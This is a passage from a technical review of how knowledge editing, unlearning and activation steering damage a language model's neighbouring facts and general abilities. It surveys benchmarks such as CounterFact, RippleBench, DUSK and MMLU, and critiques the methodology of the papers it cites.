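Takahashi and colleagues also found that, in the graphs with hubs, the loss of accuracy after an edit correlated strongly with the number of facts about the subject (0.82 to 0.94, depending on the model). Part of this is probably arithmetic, since a subject with fifty facts can lose more of them than a subject with five. Even so, an edit to a widely discussed subject puts more facts at risk, so testing it takes more prompts. Edits that moved the subject's internal representation further also tended to do more damage, although this correlation vanished in the 24-layer model with hubs.

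Among facts about the edited subject, those with a relation similar to the edited one were more likely to change. In the 6-layer model with evenly spread facts, the average similarity was 0.59 for facts that changed and 0.49 for facts that didn't, and the difference had the same sign in all six models. The evidence for two other risk factors is weaker:

- Takahashi and colleagues report that facts whose answers lie in crowded regions of the model's representation space are consistently more fragile. In one of the six models, their own figures show the reverse.
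- Facts with a "distorted" representation also changed more often. But the distortion measure compares the model's internal states before and after the edit, so it partly restates that the answer changed.

These are small models trained on three-token facts, and ROME is the only editing method tested, but the difference between near and distant facts also appears in Llama-3-8B. For each of 1,000 edits to that model, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, tested one unrelated fact about the same subject and one fact with a different subject, relation and answer. The same-subject facts were more vulnerable across the four methods, which included ROME, fine-tuning and AlphaEdit. Their benchmark, FINE-KED, divides same-subject facts into three levels by how similar the relation is to the edited one. Reporting the levels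 separately would keep results for distant relations from hiding damage to close ones.

### Shared wording

Two prompts can also be close because they use the same words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that models often represent a sentence as closer to one that has similar words but a different meaning than to a paraphrase. The effect weakens in later layers but never disappears. An edit that targets one sentence might therefore affect unrelated sentences with similar wording.

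One experiment applied 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence to Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit and used two kinds of prompts about facts that should stay the same. For an edit to "Justin Fleming was originally from", a similarly worded prompt would be "Andrew Durante was originally from". A differently worded one might be "Andrew Durante hails from". A language model wrote the differently worded prompts, with instructions to ask for the same fact about the same person while avoiding the edit's vocabulary.

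| Measure | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence over the top tokens (maximum 0.69 nats) | 0.290 | 0.242 |
| Top token changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| New answer from an edit among the top 20 tokens | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| New answer from an edit among the top 50 tokens | 8.5% | 4.3% |

Similar wording increased the divergence by about a fifth. It also doubled the share of prompts with an edit's new answer among the top 50 tokens, but made little difference to the share with it among the top 20, so most of the extra leakage was into fairly unlikely tokens. Nearly half of the top tokens changed even when the wording was different, which suggests that something other than similar wording caused most of the damage after 2,000 edits.

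The experiment may understate the effect of wording. Rizwan and colleagues chose the second kind of prompt to differ in wording from one edit, but the model had received 1,999 other edits, some of which may have used similar words. On the other hand, the original model may have been less confident in its answers to one kind of prompt, which would make those answers easier to change for reasons unrelated to the edit. Comparing prompts on which the original model was equally confident would help separate these explanations.

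Rizwan and colleagues recommend similarly worded control prompts for steering and fine-tuning as well. This is reasonable and takes little effort, although they tested only one editing method.

### Closeness in embedding space

All of these tests need someone, or a language model, to write the prompts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, instead generate neighbors with random noise. A language model turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, before the first layer processes it. Their benchmark, EVK-Bench, takes a prompt about an edited fact and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, the relation or the whole prompt:

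$$\tilde{E} = E + \Delta, \qquad \Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The result has no correct answer because it doesn't correspond to any text. EVK-Bench therefore compares the final hidden states of the original and edited models, $h$ and $h'$, by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

A value of 1, or 100%, means the two states point in the same direction. The benchmark contains 6,000 noisy prompts with $\sigma = 0.3$. It also computes the same cosine on 5,000 ordinary CounterFact prompts about subjects for which the edit's new answer was already true. In the Darrieux record, for example, one such prompt is about George Orwell's native language.

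The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B after 1,000 edits. PRUNE and RECT are editing methods that restrain the weight updates.

| Method | Old answer preferred, CounterFact neighbors | Stability, noisy prompts | Stability, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 45.2% | 52.1% | 50.6% |
| PRUNE | 56.2% | 74.1% | 64.6% |
| MEMIT | 70.1% | 83.7% | 71.4% |
| RECT | 70.7% | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 77.2% | 83.3% | 74.0% |

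Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that EVK-Bench reveals damage that conventional benchmarks miss, because methods with edit success above 90% get much lower stability scores. But edit success and cosine similarity measure different things on different scales. The rankings are more informative, and they hardly differ. Three models with two stability scores each give six rankings of the five methods, and five of these match the ranking on CounterFact's neighborhood prompts. In the exception, shown in the table, AlphaEdit falls behind MEMIT and RECT on noisy prompts by half a point or less. This is weak evidence that adding noise reveals anything new about these methods.

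### Which neighbors to test

CounterFact's neighbor prompts covered different subjects with the same relation, so they missed the largest losses, which were on other questions about the edited subject. Adding a new set of prompts after each such discovery helps only with the kinds of closeness between facts that someone has already noticed.

Embedding noise is meant to solve this problem, but no user can send a noisy embedding. Liu, Chen and colleagues plotted the noisy prompts in two dimensions, found that they occupied different regions from CounterFact's neighborhood prompts, and took this as a sign of broader coverage. Points that resemble no real prompt would also occupy different regions, so the plot does not establish broader coverage. With $\sigma = 0.3$ in each of Llama-3-8B's 4,096 dimensions, the noise added to one token has a typical length of $0.3\sqrt{4096} \approx 19$. Whether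 the noisy prompt is still near the original depends on how far apart the embeddings of real tokens are.

The ordinary prompts in EVK-Bench partly answer the objection, since they produce similar rankings. Using the noise during editing provides better evidence. When Liu, Chen and colleagues added a KL penalty on noisy prompts to AlphaEdit, the score on CounterFact's real neighborhood prompts rose from 77.2% to 80.0% on Llama-3-8B. Success on paraphrases fell from 91.8% to 90.4%, so slightly weaker edits may explain some of the gain. In a separate comparison with other settings fixed, the neighborhood score was 80.3% with $\sigma = 0.1$, 78.3% with $\sigma = 0.3$ and 77.7% with $\sigma = 0.5$. Small perturbations therefore seem to carry some information about real neighbors, while the largest ones add almost nothing to plain AlphaEdit. EVK-Bench's setting of 0.3 may be too large.

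A tester could also combine the two approaches by collecting many real prompts and using the model to find those closest to the edit. Huang and colleagues grouped edits to GPT-J by how similar the inputs to the edited layer were, and found that edits with closer neighbors damaged more facts that should have stayed the same. Damage rose most clearly where those facts were densely packed. These are correlations, and similarity at one layer misses effects that arise elsewhere, such as the changes in attention. Still, the tester needs only the original model to rank thousands of candidate prompts, so the ranking can be done before the edit. After removing facts that the edit implies, the tester can run the closest few hundred prompts with and without the edited statement in front.

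Even a thorough set of neighbors would miss some side effects. After ROME edits, Pope and colleagues found changes in answers about personality and values on prompts that were not chosen for their closeness to the edited facts.

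## Knowledge near an unlearned topic

Much more knowledge lies close to the target in unlearning than in editing, because unlearning removes a whole document or topic while an edit changes one fact. Most researchers who have measured how much of this knowledge survives find the heaviest losses near the forget set, but they agree less about how much should survive.

### Why similar examples suffer

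Dolgova and Stich derive the effect for gradient ascent in linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of an example's features. Let $x_f$ hold the features of the deleted example and $x_q$ those of an example the model should keep. Each step moves the weights along $x_f$, in the direction that increases the error on the deleted example. The prediction for $x_q$ shifts in proportion to the inner product $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$, which multiplies the two vectors feature by feature and adds up the results. With a large training set, $T$ steps of size $\eta$ raise the expected squared error on $x_q$ above that of a retrained model by about

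$$(G-1)^2\left(\frac{\langle x_q, x_f\rangle}{\|x_f\|^2}\right)^2\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data and $G = (1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2)^T$ is the factor by which the steps multiply the error on the deleted example.

Suppose $x_f = (1, 0)$ and the developer takes five steps of size 0.1. Then $G$ is about 2.49 and $(G-1)^2$ is about 2.2. A retained example at $(0.8, 0.6)$ has an inner product of 0.8 with $x_f$, so its error rises by $0.64 \times 2.2\sigma^2$, or about $1.4\sigma^2$. For an example at $(0.2, 0.98)$, the inner product is 0.2, a quarter as large, and the error rises by about $0.09\sigma^2$, a sixteenth as much. Since the error was about $\sigma^2$ before unlearning, it more than doubles for the first example and barely changes for the second. After ten steps, the increases are about $17\sigma^2$ and $1.1\sigma^2$.

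Because the formula squares the inner product, an example at $(-0.8, 0.6)$ is damaged as much as the one at $(0.8, 0.6)$. A tester who picks neighbors by highest similarity would miss the first example.

Developers often train on the retain set during or after unlearning to repair such damage. Dolgova and Stich analyze this repair for random labeling, a method that trains the model toward random answers on the forget set. They use logistic regression with at least as many features as examples. If training covers the whole retain set and runs to convergence with almost no weight decay, the unlearned model agrees on average with the retrained one on every retained example. It need not agree on anything else. Take an unseen query that mixes a retained example with the deleted one, $x_q = a\,x_r + b\,x_f$. If $s$ is the score that a model converts into a probability, then

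$$s_{\text{unlearned}}(x_q) = s_{\text{retrained}}(x_q) - b\,s_{\text{retrained}}(x_f)$$

Random labels have pushed the score for $x_f$ to zero, so the part of the query that resembles $x_f$ no longer contributes.

With $x_r = (0.8, 0.6)$ and the same $x_f$, the query halfway between them is $(0.9, 0.3)$. If both models give $x_r$ a score of 4, both assign the right answer a probability of 98%, so a tester who reused the retain set would find no damage. On the query, however, the retrained model assigns the right answer 97% and the unlearned model 88%.

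The experiments behind this theory are on image classifiers. In one, Dolgova and Stich used gradient ascent to delete half the training images of couches from a classifier of 100 kinds of object. Accuracy on all the remaining training images was then 98.6%, close to the retrained model's 99.9%. On the remaining couch images, accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 99.7% for the retrained model. Those images make up about 0.5% of the retained set, so a loss of 33 points on them lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

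Random labeling fitted the theory less well. It lowered scores by about 11 points on the remaining couch images but did not lower them on unseen couches, possibly because practical unlearning stops long before convergence.

### How far the damage reaches in language models

*PreUnlearn* measures how the effects of unlearning spread in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers sorted WikiText-103 passages into ten subject areas by embedding similarity, then drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each area. They unlearned each forget set separately with gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, a method that trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens to forget. They then ran each unlearned model on passages from all ten areas.

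For gradient ascent on Llama, they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages. The table gives the averages.

| Text | Perplexity after ÷ before | Accuracy before | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 9.3 |
| Same subject area | 3.49 | 57.9% | 3.6 |
| Other subject areas | 2.31 | 59.0% | 2.9 |

By both measures, the damage shrinks with distance from the forget set but never reaches zero. The measures differ on how selective the unlearning was: damage to text from other areas was about half that to the forget set on a log scale, but about a third by accuracy. Either way, the unlearning was poor, because the model still answered 52% of the questions about the forget set. Continuing until it could no longer answer them would probably have done more damage everywhere.

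In all six combinations of model and algorithm, average perplexity rose most on the forget set and least on other areas. Gradient ascent multiplied Qwen's perplexity on the forget set by 12.85, while NPO and UNDIAL raised it by 5% to 65%. The smaller increases partly reflect weaker forgetting, so they are not evidence of better specificity. The question test covers just one of the six combinations. Averages over broad areas also can't show isolated gaps, so testers have to search for them.

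*PreUnlearn* also tries to predict the damage before anyone runs the unlearning. Let $r_f$ and $r_e$ be the factors by which unlearning multiplies perplexity on a forget set $f$ and an evaluation set $e$. The quantity to predict is

$$\rho = \frac{\log r_e}{\log r_f}$$

A $\rho$ of 0 means no damage to the evaluation set, and a $\rho$ of 1 means as much damage as to the forget set. The averages in the table correspond to about 0.78 for the same area and 0.52 for other areas. A regression model estimates $\rho$ from 80 properties of the two sets of text, including length, variety of vocabulary and the distance between their average embeddings. That distance was the strongest single predictor, with less damage when the two sets were farther apart.

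The paper's results leave it unclear how well the prediction works. On subject areas left out of the regression's training, the paper reports a best rank correlation of 0.93 for gradient ascent, and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL across both models. A separate comparison on Llama, which the paper describes as using the same procedure, gives 0.54 and 0.59. Even at the lower correlations, the predictions would help a tester decide which subjects to check first. But the regression learns from completed unlearning runs on 90 forget sets for each model and algorithm, so it saves work only for someone who expects many more unlearning requests of the same kind.

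Dolgova and Stich describe a check that needs less compute. They take a single gradient-ascent step on a copy of the model, group the retained examples by similarity to the forget set, and see which groups lose accuracy. They use the result to choose training examples for their unlearning method, but it could also guide the choice of test prompts.

### Similar topics or similar questions

Testers usually choose neighbors by topic. For the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi, for example, *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) distinguishes direct neighbors, which have some connection to Varchi, from indirect ones, such as other Italian historians of the period. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, propose choosing neighbors by the form of the question instead. They replace names, dates and titles with a placeholder and compute

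$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of single-character edits}}{\text{length of the longer question}}$$

Changing "When was X born?" to "Where was X born?" takes two character edits, so the similarity is $1 - 2/17 \approx 0.88$. Questions with a similarity of at least 0.75 count as having the same form.

In their main experiment, they made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget ten famous people, then asked it about people closely linked to the ten, people in the same professions, and other people, using questions of the same form. A second experiment used TOFU's invented authors, who have no linked people. The table shows how far a combined score for wording, meaning, probability and correctness fell. The methods in the last two rows train the model to give replies such as "I don't know", and preference optimization also penalizes the old answers.

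| Method | Real: linked people | Real: same profession | Real: same question form | TOFU: same profession | TOFU: same question form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% | 42% | 35% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% | 61% | 61% |
| "I don't know" training | 72% | 74% | 77% | 71% | 64% |
| Preference optimization | 76% | 70% | 82% | 55% | 42% |

For real people, performance fell most on questions of the same form under every method. Chang and Lee write that TOFU shows the same pattern, but their figures show the reverse for three methods and a tie for NPO. The TOFU sets contain only 34 questions each, so the direction of the difference there is uncertain.

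It is also doubtful that sentence structure is the cause. When Chang and Lee had GPT-4o reword the questions, those that had originally shared a form with the forget set still lost more after gradient ascent, 56% against 49%. They take this as support for the role of syntax, but the reworded questions no longer have the same syntax and still ask for the same kind of fact, such as a date of birth. The shared relation explains the result at least as well. If it is the cause, this result differs from that of the ROME edits on synthetic graphs, which left facts with the same relation almost untouched.

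Another of their results, if it holds, would be evidence against topic as the main driver. After gradient ascent, scores on questions of the same form about companies, products and creative works fell by over 80%, far more than scores on questions about people. However, the table gives identical values for gradient ascent and NPO in all four non-human categories, which looks like a copying error, so someone should repeat the experiment.

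Chang and Lee then used each neighbor set as the retain set, and found that each mostly protected its own kind of question. When they combined gradient ascent with ordinary training on same-form questions, the model scored 0.54 on other same-form questions, compared with 0.29 when the retain set covered linked people. On questions about linked people, the retain set of linked people did better, 0.43 against 0.36. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) reports a smaller effect of the same sort, in which replacing a neighbor-based retain set with Wikipedia text lowered the score on neighbors by one to two points out of 100. Testers therefore have reason to include both topical and same-form neighbors, and to report them separately.

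### Distance as a curve

A handful of neighbor sets can't show where damage ends. Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measure it over thousands of topics at graded distances. Their tool starts from WMDP's hazardous biology questions. A language model assigns a topic to each question, the tool retrieves related topics from Wikipedia, and a language model turns facts about them into multiple-choice questions. If $T_d$ is the set of topics at distance $d$, the result is essentially a curve of lost accuracy:

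$$\Delta(d) = \frac{1}{|T_d|}\sum_{t \in T_d}\big[\text{acc}_f(t) - \text{acc}_{f'}(t)\big]$$

The finished benchmark covers 12,895 topics. All eight unlearning methods that Rinberg and colleagues tested lost accuracy on topics well away from the hazardous ones, and the curves differed in shape between methods. In one of their examples, a ripple runs from virology to allergies. A score on a single set of biology questions would reduce each curve to one number and make methods with quite different curves look alike.

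Testers must also choose how to measure the distance between topics. *RippleBench* allows search rank, the cosine between embeddings, or the number of links between topics in a knowledge graph. None of them reflects how the model under test represents the topics. Search rank is also inconsistent across subjects, since the tenth result for a broad subject may be closer to it than the second result for an obscure one. A curve can therefore look flat because the ranking is poor, so a tester should check that the order of topics makes sense before concluding that an intervention does equal damage at every distance.

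### Facts that both sets contain

Forget and retain sets often overlap. A newspaper may ask a developer to remove its report of an earthquake that Wikipedia also describes. A model retrained without the report would lose the newspaper's wording but still be able to describe the earthquake.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this case in *DUSK*. They invented 120 professors and described them in five documents, each written in a different style. Sixty appear in every document, and each document has twelve that appear only there. After training Llama-3-8B on all five documents, they made it unlearn one. The table shows how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones, out of 100, and its average score on six general benchmarks. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights.

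| Model | Facts only in the deleted document | Facts in all five | Facts only in the other four | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |

Retraining barely lowers the score on the shared facts, while gradient ascent cuts it roughly in half. The general benchmarks barely reflect this loss. The task vector leaves their average equal to the original model's but lowers the score on shared facts by 36 points.

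The size of the losses depends partly on a stopping rule. Jeung and colleagues ended each run at the first epoch in which the score on facts from the other four documents fell below 70, so every method in the table had to lower that score somewhat. But the rule can't explain why most methods did worse, relative to retraining, on the shared facts. A more likely reason is that the deleted document also states those facts, and gradient ascent lowers the probability of every sentence in it. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, by Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, addresses part of this problem by unlearning only selected tokens and leaving common words alone.

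### Harmless questions beside the forgotten topic

Hu and colleagues built BLUR, which mixes forgotten and harmless material in one prompt, by reworking four existing benchmarks. These cover TOFU's invented authors, Harry Potter, hazardous knowledge and famous people. They measured how much of the original model's answer to a harmless question reappeared in the unlearned model's reply. In models unlearned with gradient ascent, this share fell when a forgotten question came first, from 0.31 to 0.14 for Harry Potter, from 0.23 to 0.06 for hazardous knowledge, and from 0.25 to 0.09 for famous people.

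These falls probably overstate the damage. The original model might also give a shorter or differently worded answer when asked two questions, and Hu and colleagues do not report its score on the combined prompts. That baseline can matter a lot, since the unedited GPT-J lost 20 points on CounterFact+ when the edited statement came first.

Hu and colleagues' multiple-choice test is cleaner because the right answer and its format stay the same. Replacing wrong options in MMLU with terms from the forgotten material lowered RMU's accuracy from 61% to 50%, but barely changed the accuracy of gradient ascent and NPO. Hu and colleagues suggest that those two methods make the forgotten terms less likely, so the wrong options become easier to reject.

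*RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares three unlearning methods, RMU, RMU-LAT and RA², on MMLU questions with different amounts of hazardous context. The context is either terms from the removed domain inserted into the question, a whole WMDP example placed before it, or a short cue related to the hazard. RMU moves activations on forget text toward a random vector, and RMU-LAT adds adversarial training to RMU. RA² moves these activations toward nearby activations from retain text instead.

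| Method | Plain question | Hazardous terms inserted | WMDP example first | Hazard-related cue first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56.4% | 51.5% | 29.4% | 50.0% |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5% | 46.5% | 24.6% | 42.2% |
| RA² | 56.6% | 55.7% | 43.0% | 56.2% |

Guessing would score 25%. The three methods score almost the same on plain questions, but with a WMDP example in front, RMU scores close to guessing and RMU-LAT scores no better than guessing. An unrelated example can distract any model, so some of the fall may have nothing to do with unlearning. But distraction alone doesn't explain why RA² scores 14 points higher than RMU on the same prompts. For the cue test, Ling and colleagues also pair each hazard-related cue with a harmless one and compare how far each moves the model's answer scores from the original model's. This separates the effect of the topic from the effect of having any prefix.

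RMU probably fails here because it produces meaningless activations for hazardous text, and attention can carry these to later tokens in the prompt. In one example, Ling and colleagues asked which pigment makes plants green. The RMU model answered correctly, but it produced gibberish when the question followed a preface that mentioned biosecurity. A biology teacher or a hospital safety officer could easily write such a prompt.

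### Where the forget set ends

Hu and colleagues ask how a model that has unlearned bioweapons should respond to a question about Botox for migraines. The treatment is ordinary medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a potential weapon. If the model can't answer, one tester will count the failure as collateral damage and another will count it as successful removal.

The same difficulty arises with less dangerous material. As an example of a test for a model that has forgotten J. K. Rowling, Chang and Lee ask for Emma Watson's first lead role, with "Harry Potter" as the answer. They count this as knowledge about Watson, which the model should keep. But it also links Watson to Rowling's best-known work, so someone who wanted every trace of Rowling removed might expect the model to forget it.

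Researchers have drawn the line in quite different places:

| Source | What should go | What should stay |
|---|---|---|
| *PreUnlearn* | Fifty chosen passages | All other passages, including those on the same subject |
| Chang and Lee | Facts about the chosen people | Facts about anyone else, including close associates |
| *RippleBench* | The hazardous topics | Left open |
| Jeung and colleagues | Facts found only in the deleted document | Facts that a remaining document also supports |
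| Hu and colleagues | Answers to the forget questions | Answers on unrelated subjects, even beside a forget question |
| *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* | The target facts, however a question is worded | Every fact that doesn't overlap with the target |
| Ling and colleagues | The chosen knowledge and any help in inferring or finding it | Answers that give no such help, whatever the context |

Moving a result from one row to another can change whether it counts as intended or as damage. In the *PreUnlearn* experiment, the 9.3-point loss on the forget set counts as intended. But many facts in those Wikipedia passages must also appear elsewhere in the training data. Under the rule that Jeung and colleagues use, such facts should stay, so much of the loss would count as damage.

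Their rule follows from the retrained baseline, so it has the same weakness with hazardous knowledge. A recipe for a pathogen is no less dangerous when a second website also has it. The rule that Ling and colleagues use is better for hazardous knowledge, but applying it takes expert judgment, because someone has to decide whether an explanation of how laboratories grow viruses helps a person infer the recipe.

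*RippleBench* avoids the decision: "We do not prescribe what a good ripple curve should look like." That is reasonable for a measuring tool, but a developer who uses it still has to say which part of the curve is acceptable. Hu and colleagues avoided the decision differently. They replaced the neighbor questions in the benchmark on famous people with questions on unrelated subjects, because they considered the original questions too close to the forgotten people to be sure that the knowledge should survive. The new questions are easier to defend, but they don't test the nearby knowledge that unlearning is most likely to damage.

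*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* argues that the retain set "defines the effective forget set", because knowledge it doesn't protect can be lost even if nobody chose to remove it. RMU's WikiText retain set, for instance, left harmless virology unprotected. The paper introduces SUITE, a set of training data and tests that marks the boundary between facts to forget and facts to keep, with probes that are close in meaning, syntax or vocabulary. Training existing methods on this data improved them substantially. Often even the forget set is a guess. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* notes that a request usually begins with one unwanted output, and someone then has to find the data responsible.

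In a made-up example, a model has unlearned dangerous virology, and a tester asks it 300 questions that the original model answered correctly. It now gets 80 of 100 wrong on growing viruses in the laboratory, 20 of 100 on vaccines and 3 of 100 on allergies. The collateral loss is 23 answers out of 200 (11.5%) if growing viruses counts as part of the target, and 103 out of 300 (34%) if it doesn't.

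Reporting the three rates separately lets readers apply their own boundary. The tester should still have specialists label the questions before the unlearning, with a separate label for those they disagree on. Otherwise, a developer who sees the 80 wrong answers has a strong incentive to decide that laboratory methods were part of the target.

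## Downstream task benchmarks

Questions near an edit or a forget set test only whether particular facts survived. To check whether the model can still solve a math problem or follow instructions, testers run the original and changed models on a benchmark suite, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule for each, and compare the scores.

Benchmark scores are easier to interpret than KL divergence. Most readers can judge a fall from 46% to 27% on an exam, but few know whether a KL of 0.4 nats matters. Benchmarks can also distinguish between models with similar perplexity. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by gentle fine-tuning. Perplexity rose from 9.8 to 29.0, while the MMLU score stayed at 62.75%. Random noise in the weights raised perplexity slightly less, to 26.0, but cut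 the MMLU score to 37.25%.

### The usual suite

Most suites draw on a few well-known benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects, with four options each | 14,042 questions | Share correct (guessing gives 25%) |
| GSM8K | School math word problems | 1,319 problems | Share with the right final number |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a popular misconception | 817 questions | Share correct, in the multiple-choice version |
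| MT-Bench | Two-turn conversations | 80 conversations | Average mark from 1 to 10, given by another language model |

A tester can score a multiple-choice question by having the model write an answer and looking for the chosen option in the text, or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options. Scoring written answers also tests whether the model can still produce a readable answer. Comparing probabilities always yields a choice, even from a model that can no longer write a sentence.

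However, benchmarks that score written answers can cause false alarms. In *Angular Steering* (2025), which steers a model by rotating its activations, scores on a short version of GSM8K varied with the angle, partly because the steered model often reached the right number but was marked wrong for its format.

### Scores after knowledge edits

*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu et al., 2024) tested four editing methods on eight tasks, including summarization, dialogue and math. One of the methods, KN, changes the neurons most closely linked to a fact. A single KN edit reduced LLaMA-1 7B's performance to nearly zero on all eight tasks.

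Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tested how many edits a model could withstand. The table shows MMLU scores for Llama-2-7B, which scored 45.9% before editing. PMET is another method that locates and rewrites stored facts, while MEND trains a second network to compute the weight changes.

| Method | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
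| KN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | 45.7% | 27.0% | 0.1% | Not reported |
| MEMIT | 45.7% | 45.7% | 44.3% | 0% |
| PMET | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% |
| MEND | 45.7% | 45.9% | 45.8% | 45.7% |

The number of edits a model can withstand depends on the model as well as the editing method. PMET left Llama-2-7B's scores intact after 1,000 edits but reduced Mistral-7B's to zero after 20. The study focuses on general ability rather than edit success, so the flat scores for PMET and MEND could mean either that these methods do little damage or that many of their edits had little effect.

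After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B had lost only 3% of its original MMLU score but 32% of its GSM8K score, which fell from 14.4% to 9.9%. These figures, reported by Li and colleagues, don't fit well with their conclusion that editing harms all abilities roughly equally. GSM8K may show damage earlier than MMLU because a math problem takes several steps, and an error in any of them can make the answer wrong.

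The zeros in the table are far below the 25% expected from guessing because Li and colleagues had the model write its answers. After 100 ROME edits, it answered one math problem by repeating "4." For their two safety tests, TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, they instead compared the probabilities of fixed options. They used ToxiGen to have a model classify 940 statements as hateful or not. After 100 MEMIT edits, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored zero on MMLU, GSM8K and two other ability tests, but its ToxiGen score rose from 49.0% to 58.4%.

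Many of the heavily edited models in the study scored exactly 43.3% or 56.7% on ToxiGen. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if some models always chose one label and the rest always chose the other. A tester who looked only at the safety score could mistake the broken model for a safer one, although it had not become better at recognizing hate speech.

Newer methods can preserve most downstream performance through thousands of edits. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports that its method kept nearly all of a model's ability in math, sentiment classification and logical inference after 10,000 simultaneous edits, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit substantially damaged these abilities after thousands. *EngramEdit* (2026), which changes only the stored vectors for selected short word sequences, kept over 96% of the average score on six tasks after 5,000 edits. The average hides a noticeably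 larger drop on one of the six, MRPC (paraphrase detection).

These figures come from the papers that introduced the methods, and earlier methods have often done worse in later tests. Gu and colleagues proposed RECT, which keeps the 40% of an edit's weight changes that are largest relative to the original weights and discards the rest. It preserved most abilities better in runs of up to 20 edits, but they said they didn't know whether it would work for more. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested RECT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with edits that insert free-form text instead of single facts. The model's MMLU score fell from 70.4% to 9.3% within 100 edits with RECT, but was still 64.9% after 500 edits with ManiEdit's own method.

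AlphaEdit's record is similar. It lasted longest in one of the comparisons of long editing runs described earlier, but Anand found that 1,000 edits reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 27.5% on MMLU, close to guessing. Anand had estimated the usual inputs to the edited layers from 20,000 text samples instead of the standard 100,000, which might have contributed to the drop. MEMIT and a more aggressive form of fine-tuning also reduced Mistral-7B to chance. In all three cases, edit success stayed at 100% and results on neighborhood prompts looked normal, so the standard editing tests would have missed the damage.

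Many papers shorten the benchmark to save time. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) tracked MMLU over 10,000 edits with only 200 questions. The standard error of an accuracy $A$ on $N$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}}$$

which is about 3.5 points for a 60% score on 200 questions. That is precise enough to show that AlphaEdit and RECT fell to near-random performance and the paper's own method, GEdit, did not. It is too imprecise to show that GEdit did no harm.

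### Scores under steering

Researchers use benchmarks to find how strong a steering vector can be before the model's performance starts to degrade. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to recognizable concepts, by adding each one to Claude 3 Sonnet at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, MMLU accuracy stayed close to its normal level for every feature. Outside that range it dropped sharply, and PubMedQA, a test on medical research, gave similar results.

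Other behavior changed within the supposedly harmless range. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9%. Anthropic could therefore use MMLU to identify which strengths made the model unusable, but not to check whether a usable strength changed only the targeted behavior.

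The safe range also varies more than the Anthropic result might suggest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compared three steering methods at strengths chosen for normal use. One kept the model within about 3 points of its original MMLU score. Another lost about 4 points when steering toward compassion and 16 when steering toward honesty. The third lost 7 points for compassion and 13 for honesty, and its score fell below 25% in one test at higher strengths. A developer who changes the method or the target therefore has to measure the range again.

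Goyal and Daumé distinguish general specificity, which covers fluency and unrelated abilities, from how well a model preserves behavior related to the target and how well that behavior holds up on unusual inputs. Ordinary benchmark suites mainly measure general specificity. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), for instance, steering made jailbreaks more successful but typically changed scores on MMLU and a trivia test by less than 5%.

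### Gains that cancel losses

As in the compression test by Blagojevich and Sunderland, a nearly unchanged score can hide many changed answers. Let $b$ be the number of questions that the original model gets right and the changed model gets wrong, and $c$ the number that go the other way. Then

$$\text{change in score} = \frac{c-b}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{N}$$

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, measured accuracy and the share of answers that flipped in compressed models, mostly ones stored at lower numerical precision. Across seven tasks, accuracy differed from the original model's by at most about 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The flip rate also tracked KL divergence closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 across the compressed models on MMLU.

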